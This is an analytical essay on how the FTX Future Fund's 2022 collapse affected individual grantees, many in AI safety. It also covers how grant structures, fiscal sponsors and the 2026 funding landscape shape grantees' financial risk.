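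West and his critics can both be right, because an average change of half a point could mean that most people hardly changed their minds while a few dozen became very unhappy. If many of those 45 people had lost a grant, the survey would be good evidence of how much grantees suffered, but the published figures don't show whether any of them had.

The half-point fall also depends on memory. Sleegers and Moss give an average of 7.26 for the 2020 survey and 6.95 for people who answered the 2022 survey after the crash, a smaller difference of 0.31. For *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) asked people a year later how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. Those whose earlier answers they could trace remembered an average of 6.9, but had said 7.4 at the time. That error is about as large as the fall that West and the commenters were arguing over.

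This later survey ran from December 2023 to January 2024 and had 398 respondents. Average satisfaction had fallen by another 0.22 points since the end of 2022. Respondents could explain their dissatisfaction in their own words, and funding was one of eight themes in their answers. But that theme combined the shortage of money after FTX with complaints about how few donors controlled funding and how funders communicated.

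In the later survey, about 4% of respondents, or 17 people, said they had stopped working on any effective altruism projects. They could include grantees who ran out of money and took ordinary jobs, as well as people who quit in disgust. Moss and his colleagues warn that people who had pulled away completely were much less likely to answer the survey.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered the funding needs of the movement's core organisations rather than individuals, and had 25 respondents from the forum. To find AI safety researchers who had lost money, a survey would have to ask about people's work, what stage their grant had reached and how long they could pay their bills, and none of these surveys did.

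### Comparing the known cases

Without such a survey, any comparison of severity rests on first-hand or second-hand accounts of about ten people's situations. The table covers the accounts that are detailed enough to compare.

| Grantee | Grant stage | Hard to undo | Cushion | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbinian Kettnaker | Approved but unpaid | Had started a PhD | His college held his place | Left after four months |
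| Woman who moved abroad | Probably partly paid | Had left her job and country | None known | Paid to move home and start again |
| Anonymous forum writer | Probably partly paid | Had left a job and moved city | None known | Severe depression and the cost of therapy |
| Anthony Fleming | At least partly paid | Was spending the grant on rent | None known | Feared having to repay it |
| Markus Amalthea Magnuson | Final checks unfinished | Had spent a summer on the proposal | Another grant for his current work | No income arranged for 2023 |
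| Grantee with a co-founder | Approved but unpaid | Nothing known | Could get an ordinary job | Might lose the co-founder |
| Freelance researcher | Fully paid | Nothing | Savings and other clients | Stopped one project |

Kettnaker, the woman who moved abroad and the anonymous writer seem to have fared worst, though the last two may be the same person. All had rearranged their lives around the grant before the collapse. The freelance researcher had changed very little and had other income. Magnuson is in between, because his plans depended on the money but he had not yet hired anyone.

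Savings probably mattered as much as commitments, but few people mention them. The freelance researcher had some, and Fleming's comment suggests that he had little else to live on. Someone with a year's expenses saved can move home, wait for a new funder or finish the project anyway, while someone with only a month's may have to take the first job that comes up.

Immigration status is even harder to trace. Magnuson needed an employment contract to meet the residency requirements for a planned move to Belgium, but nothing suggests that he risked having to leave a country where he already lived. Kettnaker's tuition fee of about £27,000 a year is far above what British students usually pay for a doctorate, so he was probably paying the overseas rate and may have needed a visa. Students on British visas generally lose the right to stay if they suspend their studies for more than about two months.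 Howcroft does not mention Kettnaker's immigration status, but if he was on a visa, he would have had to give up his home in Cambridge as well as his course.

Grantees' chances of finding new money depended heavily on whether they worked in one of the three fields in Open Philanthropy's call. The FTX Future Fund reported that, by June 2022, 167 of its 262 grants and investments were for AI, biological and other catastrophes, or effective altruism. The remaining 95, or 36%, were for areas such as economic growth, relations between great powers and better institutions for producing knowledge. The categories do not match exactly, but roughly a third of the fund's recipients worked outside the fields invited by Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder. AI safety researchers were better placed than most because they could apply there, though they still faced a higher standard.

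### Whether unpaid grantees fared worse than paid ones

In money alone, grantees who had not yet been paid were hit harder than those who had. Suppose two researchers were each due $20,000 for six months' work, and only one had received it when FTX failed. Even if the paid researcher expected a one-in-four chance of having to return everything, they were $15,000 better off on average, and they had cash for the winter. The gap looks wider in hindsight, because there appears to be no public account of the FTX estate suing an individual grantee.

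The known cases don't follow this pattern closely. The woman who moved abroad had probably received part of her grant and was much worse off than Magnuson, who had received nothing. Being paid had probably made the move possible. People waiting for a first payment were more likely to still have their old job or flat, so they had less to undo. Kettnaker is an exception because his academic year began in October whether or not the money had arrived.

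Grantees who had received only part of their money may therefore have been the most exposed. They had started work, needed the next instalment to continue, and might be asked to return the first. Grantees who had been paid in full at least had enough to finish, if they felt able to spend it. This explanation fits the seven cases, but seven are too few to establish it. Unpaid grantees who had made no changes in their lives also had little reason to post, which would make unpaid grantees as a group look worse off than they were.

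### Whether newcomers fared worse than established researchers

Newcomers had fewer other places to seek funding. The fund's staff reported in June 2022 that they would not by default have heard of most of the projects that regrantors found. Many of the small grants were for people still learning the field. Other funders were unlikely to know them either, and a newcomer whose only contact was a regrantor no longer knew anyone who could fund them.

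Established grantees of the remaining funders had better protection. In Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), Holden Karnofsky promised to honour existing commitments and to pay for whatever was needed to avoid harmful disruption to core grantees' work. A researcher Open Philanthropy already supported could therefore lose a Future Fund grant and still have a funder with reason to continue supporting them. Someone with a first grant from a regrantor had to compete with everyone else as the standard for funding rose.

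But newcomers often had less to lose. Their grants were smaller, and students with summer stipends had probably finished the work. A programmer who had spent three months learning about alignment could go back to programming more easily than someone who had spent six years on a theory that only a few people understood.

Long involvement could also make the loss more painful, as it did for the anonymous writer, whose friends were nearly all in the movement. The survey results on mental health are consistent with this, since the most involved respondents reported more harm. Veterans were probably more likely than newcomers to lose their sense of belonging, but less likely to be left without a funder. The *EA Survey 2022* doesn't settle which loss was worse. People who had joined recently were more satisfied with the community than earlier members, but those who had joined in 2022 were less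 likely to expect to stay.

None of the named people who describe losses in detail is an AI safety researcher, new or established, so this claim is largely untested for that group. It is plausible for financial losses because of how the remaining funders chose whom to support.

### Whether a university affiliation protected people

Kettnaker's case counts against this claim. His affiliation as a doctoral student left him with a large tuition bill and a deadline for paying it, and he could not continue his doctorate without paying. An independent philosopher who lost the same stipend would not have had that bill, and could have moved somewhere cheap and continued to write.

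His college gave him until the end of January to find money and let him keep the option of returning, though neither helped him pay rent. No one gave the woman who moved abroad as much protection.

A salary that does not depend on the grant, such as Lionel Levine's at Cornell, protects people at universities. Students and postdoctoral researchers often do not have one, because their posts may last only as long as a professor's grant. Their protection depends on whether the department can cover a gap in funding, which rich departments can do more easily than poor ones.

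Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers with large grants at leading universities, but described only one, Kettnaker, who had to leave. A summary line above her article places Kettnaker "among drop outs", which suggests there were others. Most of the 20 may have been safe, since a reporter writing about academics who had lost grants would have wanted more such stories. The others may also have received their money in time or not wanted to talk. Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge did not answer her questions, so it is unclear whether they used their own money to keep anyone on.

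### Who had reason to write, and who had reason to keep quiet

People looking for money had the most reason to describe their losses. Magnuson was raising funds again when he wrote about his, and the anonymous writer asked readers to help pay for therapy. People who quickly replaced their lost funding had no need to ask for help, so those whose problems were still unsolved are overrepresented in public accounts, though this does not make either account less true.

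Fear of clawbacks, by contrast, gave paid grantees a reason to keep quiet. A grantee who posted that they had $40,000 of FTX's money in a savings account was also telling the estate where the money was. The American student with more than $150,000 spoke to Howcroft only anonymously and would not discuss how they were trying to return it. Paid grantees are therefore probably underrepresented, especially those with large sums left. The fund's former staff knew the most about who was waiting for payment, but four of them did not respond to Howcroft's messages and the fifth declined to comment.

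The people hit hardest may have stopped posting, since someone who has left AI safety for an unrelated job has little reason to log in to an effective altruism forum or fill in its surveys. Rethink Priorities raised this problem about its own results, but noted that angry people might be more likely to respond. It could not say which effect was larger.

Reporters also choose which cases to cover. Kettnaker is the best-known grantee partly because a Cambridge student forced to leave his degree makes a better story than a freelancer who dropped one client.

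Many of the accounts are also very early. Fleming, Peter Slattery and the grantee with a co-founder all commented in November 2022, when nobody knew whether the estate would demand money back or whether another funder would step in. They described their fears, and apparently none of them published an account of what happened next. Of the people in the table, only Kettnaker, the anonymous writer and the freelance researcher described their situation several months after the collapse.

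These biases push in different directions, so the public accounts could make the typical loss look worse or milder than it was. The accounts almost certainly understate how many people were affected. About 40 people had applied to Nonlinear for emergency money when its intern gave a count, four times as many as have left a usable public account.

Open Philanthropy is much better placed to answer these questions, because its application form asked affected grantees how much the fund had promised them, how much of that they had not received and how soon they needed an answer. Outsiders would learn more about hardship from even a short table of these responses, without names, than from 1,312 satisfaction ratings.

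### How many individuals were affected

The only large figure is the American student's guess, reported by Howcroft, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. The student based the guess on online groups, which can include people who never got a grant, and some members may belong to more than one group.

The guess looks high given the fund's own figures. At the pace of its first four months, the fund would have made about 240 grants under $50,000 by the end of October. Some of these would have gone to non-students, groups and prizes, and many student grants were for less than $10,000.

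The pace may have increased, however. The FTX Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, but they had used only about $31 million of it by mid-June, and more than half of them had not yet made a grant. If they had spent the remaining $69 million in the same mix of large and small grants, they would have added roughly 245 small ones, for a total of about 365. They probably made fewer, because the fund's total across all three routes rose by only $28 million between June and 1 September, although regrantors may have rushed to make grants before the regranting deadline.

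It is easier to reach hundreds of students by counting those funded through someone else's grant. A single regrant of up to $490,000 paid for the ML Safety Scholars Program, in which up to 100 students spent nine weeks of the summer learning about machine learning and its safety. That is less than $5,000 each, below the range the student gave, and the course should have been over by November. The student may have been roughly right about how many students were connected to the fund's money but wrong about how much each got.

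Far fewer people would have been waiting for a payment when the money stopped. If the fund was one or two months behind with its small grants, 30 to 60 recipients would have been waiting. About 36% of all regrants by June were for AI, so perhaps 10 to 20 of those recipients worked on AI safety or something close to it. A rush of recommendations in September could have doubled these numbers. These estimates exclude people waiting for a second instalment or a larger grant, and anyone whose living costs came out of an organisation's grant.

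The estimate is rough, but it is similar to the 40 or so applications Nonlinear received. It also fits Open Philanthropy's career transition grants, which would have reached about 15 to 44 people at typical grant sizes. Paid grantees could apply for both kinds of help, and many people may have applied for neither, so neither figure is a count of unpaid grantees. The true number could be in the low hundreds if the autumn backlog was much longer than two months, which only the fund's payment records could show.

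## How to make an individual grant survive its funder

Grantees and grant-makers can decide how much a grantee depends on the next payment, even though a grantee cannot keep a funder solvent. Most choices that reduce one risk increase another, as a small calculation shows.

### How long the money lasts

Runway is the number of months a person can pay their costs from money in hand:

runway = (savings + spendable grant money − committed one-off costs) ÷ monthly spending

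Grant money is spendable if it has arrived, its terms allow the grantee to live on it, and the grantee is willing to use it. Promised money does not count, nor does a grant left untouched for fear of a clawback. Committed one-off costs are one-time bills the grantee cannot avoid, such as tax on money already received or a flight home.

In this invented example, Ana and Ben each win $48,000 for a year's research starting on 1 January. Each spends $4,000 a month, has $6,000 in savings and would need $2,000 to move home. Ana gets the whole grant on 1 January, while Ben gets $12,000 at the start of each quarter. Their funder goes bankrupt on 30 April. Neither owes any tax.

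| | Ana (whole year in advance) | Ben (quarterly) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant money received | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| Grant money spent | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Grant money left | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Runway if nobody asks for repayment | 9 months | 3 months |
| Runway if they stop spending the grant | 1 month | 1 month |
| Most the estate could demand | $48,000 | $24,000 |

If nobody asks for repayment, Ana can finish her project with a month to spare, and Ben has until the end of July to find other money.

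Suppose the estate writes to both in early May and asks for everything back. If they stop spending the grant while they take advice, each has only savings to live on, and Ana loses the benefit of her advance. If they had to repay in full immediately, each would be $10,000 short, not counting the cost of moving home, because they have spent the same amount. The advance has not made Ana poorer than Ben, but the estate could try to claw back twice as much from her.

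She could end up much worse off if the demand came later. By the end of October she would have spent $40,000 of the grant, and a demand for all of it would leave her $34,000 short. Ben's grant money would have run out in June. If he had then found a job and kept his savings, he would be $18,000 short but would have a wage to repay it from. The estate's lawyers would also have more reason to pursue $48,000 than $24,000.

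Paying in instalments also carries a smaller legal risk. Ben's second payment, unlike Ana's single payment, fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, and a US bankruptcy estate can bring a preference claim to recover payments made in that period.

### Payment in full or in instalments

Paying in instalments lets grant-makers stop funding a failed project and lose less if the grantee takes a job halfway through. For the grantee, instalments reduce the sum at risk of clawback but make a sudden stop in funding more dangerous. Ben was also lucky with the date. If the funder had failed on 31 March, he would have had no grant money left and a runway of one month.

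A grant-maker could avoid the worst of this by paying one instalment ahead. If Ben had received $24,000 in January and $12,000 in both April and July, his runway at the end of April would have been six months. He would have had at least three months of grant money in hand until the final quarter. The grant-maker would have had to pay $12,000 earlier than planned and had less control over the work during the last three months.

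For small grants, a single payment is simpler. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety and biosecurity, pays a lump sum of up to $20,000 under its *Rapid Grants* scheme, and grantees can use it for living costs. BlueDot decides in about five days on average, but pays only after the grantee submits a claim and it completes any checks.

### Resigning before or after the money arrives

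Waiting for the grant money to arrive before resigning or moving protects grantees from losses like the worst of those in 2022. But a job offer may expire or a course may begin while they wait.

An award letter is a poor reason to resign from a job, because it may be only an offer. *Grant Funding Award* is a letter template from SFC, the company that sends out grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of the larger funders of AI safety. It describes the award as an "offer" of money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. To accept, recipients must sign the terms and return them with their bank details by a deadline.

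A solvent funder can also change its mind. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth on 3 October 2026, three days after publishing it, because it objected to public statements he had made. He had already received a grant through SFF's faster scheme, but the funders would not pay the rest.

Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026 that lets several donors split the cost of a grant, explains more fully than most when it pays and what happens if a donor defaults. Applicants should get their money within a month of hearing they were successful, or later if they live outside the United States. They could still fail the final checks, though the platform expects this to be very rare. Donors promise to send their money within two months. If one doesn't, the platform bars that donor from future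 rounds and tries to find a replacement, but no one guarantees the money.

The platform can also support researchers for part of the wait between rounds. Donors can give chosen individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of them pays a researcher $10,000 now, the first $10,000 that the next round awards the researcher replenishes that budget. This shifts the risk from a researcher about to give up a salary to someone with a grant budget, who can better afford it.

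Grant-makers without such a system could start the grant period on the day the money arrives and not expect the grantee to resign before then. That would not have helped Kettnaker, whose university set the start date. Someone in his position should know before enrolling how they would pay for the first term without the grant.

### A grant to the person or a job with a fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that receives money for a project that lacks charitable status, makes sure the money goes to charitable work, and usually takes a fee. Some sponsors pass the money on as a grant, while others employ the person who does the work.

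When the funder fails, only the sponsor's employees get the usual protections of a job, such as notice. The funder's estate would also probably pursue the sponsor before its staff, who could argue that they had earned their wages by working.

Most of the sponsorship available to AI safety researchers seems to be of the weaker kind. In 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* invited individuals to apply and named Hack Club Bank as a fiscal sponsor for those who needed one. The scheme recommended $9.62 million in grants that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone Commons now offers sponsorship to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, but does not mention employing them. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, which pay people to move into the field full-time, come with an agreement that rules out any employment relationship.

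A sponsor also adds another organisation that can fail. The Meridian Institute used to administer an AI safety fund for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over the fund itself, as Manifund reports. Someone paid through a failing sponsor might not find a replacement so easily. Setting up an employer can also delay the first payment, as Magnuson found, and a sponsor with no reserves may not be able to pay staff through their notice period. A grant-maker could ask a sponsor to hold two months' salary in reserve for each person, which would tie up money but give that person some protection.

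### Money for tax and the journey home

If Ana and Ben each owed 20% tax on what they had received, Ana's runway would fall from 9 months to 6.6 and Ben's from 3 months to 1.8. Ana would lose more because she would owe tax on the whole year's money, including the part the estate might demand back. Neither could rely on the funder to withhold the tax. BlueDot, for instance, is a British organisation that does not issue American tax forms or give tax advice.

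A reserve for tax and the journey home reduces the risk that a grantee ends up in debt or stuck abroad. But it leaves less for research, and unspent money is the easiest to ask a grantee to return. Under BlueDot's terms, a grantee who gets a full-time job must return any unspent money. Before accepting a grant, grantees should therefore ask for written confirmation that the budget includes tax and the cost of returning home.

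A grant-maker could add the cost of a grantee's journey home to the first payment. At $2,000 each, as in the example, this would cost $100,000 for 50 grantees, about as much as funding two more researchers like Ana. If most of the grants went to people who didn't move, the grant-maker would do better to fund the two researchers. But the travel money seems worth including in grants that require someone to emigrate.

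### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), run by EA Funds, a part of CEA, had been an obvious place for independent researchers to apply after FTX failed. It closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained why in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

Parikh wrote that there were few large grant programmes in AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, and that other funders had since built them. He and his fellow managers also had other work they thought would do more good. They had mostly made grants part-time, and he doubted that full-time grant-making would give people the close knowledge of technical work needed to spot neglected ideas.

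His last reason was that many of the grants that excited him most, such as grants to individuals, were legally complex for CEA. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found that he was limiting his options to suit CEA. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but did not want to keep working that way.

The LTFF's closure was much easier on applicants than the Future Fund's collapse had been. The LTFF's managers stayed to decide how to spend the money, and set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects. They passed most pending applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission, and promised everyone an answer. Nobody had to worry that a bankrupt company might try to reclaim the money.

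But the fund had become much less useful to individuals well before it closed. It made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, and its public database lists only 20 for 2025, according to Manifund. Anyone counting on a renewal could have lost it without any announcement.

### Who funds individuals now

EA Funds put the remaining $0.9 million or so into a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. Its *Transformative AI Fund* page invites individuals and new organisations to apply at any time and lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The starting money would pay for about 18 grants of $50,000, so the fund needs new donors soon.

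In its launch post, EA Funds acknowledged that slow decisions push people into safer options like a PhD or a secure job, because "People need to eat and keep the lights on." It made quick, reliable answers a priority but would not publish a target until it could meet one. By November the stated response time was six to eight weeks, with a warning on the form that answers were taking longer. None of the fund's grants were public yet, but the database did not yet cover the quarter in which the fund would have made its first grants.

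BlueDot makes far more grants. Its *Grants* page lists 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, averaging about $3,200 each, and 84 Career Transition Grants worth $5.3 million, averaging about $63,000 each. In September 2026 BlueDot also took over Coefficient Giving's programme for funding individuals' career changes.

Doctoral students may have lost funding options in this handover. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* had offered money for graduate study, but BlueDot generally does not pay for a master's or a PhD. The Future of Life Institute has also paused its PhD fellowship. A student who lost a grant partway through a doctorate would now have fewer funders to apply to.

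Regranting has survived on a smaller scale. Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023, and its *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors. The Future Fund's regrantors spent about six times as much in their first few months.

The programme can help people a larger funder might miss. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $7,200 grant in 2023 that let Rob Long spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose this example to attract donors, so it doesn't show how the average grant turns out.

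Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund names its regrantors, and it says it publishes more detail on each grant than any other AI safety grant-maker (Manifund, 2025). If Manifund closed, a grantee could show another funder which regrantor had supported them and why. The disadvantage is less privacy, which matters to anyone who doesn't want their employer to know they are planning to leave.

### Several funders, but few donors

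Someone who gets half their funding from each of two funders loses only half their income if one fails. But they have to write two sets of applications and reports, and the remaining half may be too little to do the work.

Some funders' terms also discourage grantees from having other income. Coefficient Giving asked grantees to report any other income and reserved the right to change the grant in response. BlueDot does not let people hold even a part-time job while on a Career Transition Grant. Both rules stop donors from paying for time that someone else is already buying. But the freelance researcher coped with FTX's collapse partly because she had other clients, and a BlueDot grantee would probably have to give up such clients.

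Funders with different names may also rely on the same donors. Suppose two funders each have a 10% chance of stopping payments in a given year. The chance that both stop is 1% if they are independent, but it could be close to 10% if both depend on one donor. The table shows where the main schemes open to individuals get their money.

| Scheme | Size of grant | Time to an answer | Known sources of money |
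|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's two schemes | Up to $200,000 | About 5 days to 2 weeks | Coefficient Giving and others |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks or longer | The LTFF's remaining money; seeking donors |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size | About 2 months at first | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the LTFF and others |
| SFF's faster grants | No fixed size | Varies | Mainly Tallinn |
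| Manifund's regrantors | Mostly small | Often days | Many donors |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First reply within 21 days | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million of the $71 million that BlueDot has raised. SFF recommended $63.1 million in grants in its main 2026 round, all of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn also offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round if other donors gave as much. If enough of them had withdrawn, Lightcone Commons could have lost his money too. A researcher with grants from BlueDot and Lightcone Commons may therefore have two funders and still depend heavily on Moskovitz.

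These donors' fortunes could also fall together. *AI stocks could crash*, a forum post, argued that many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI companies. It noted that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation still appeared to own shares in Meta and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. The post predicted that a crash in AI shares would come when other investments were also falling, and said donors' capital might halve.

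New money may increase this dependence. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give away, and Manifund wants staff at AI companies to pay into their own regranting budgets. The field would have many more donors, but a large share of them would own stock in the same few companies. People who want to give elsewhere are also losing two options. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can reports that both funds it relied on to reduce global catastrophic risks are closing, and that it will not evaluate the Transformative AI Fund until early 2027.

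One exception is the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. However, it does not accept unsolicited applications.

A fall in share prices would also do less damage than FTX's fraud, because most donors would be poorer but not bankrupt, and grantees could usually keep what they had already received. Unpaid instalments and renewals would be most at risk. In the example, Ana could finish her year, but Ben would need another source of income by the end of July. Many other people applying to the same donors might need one too.
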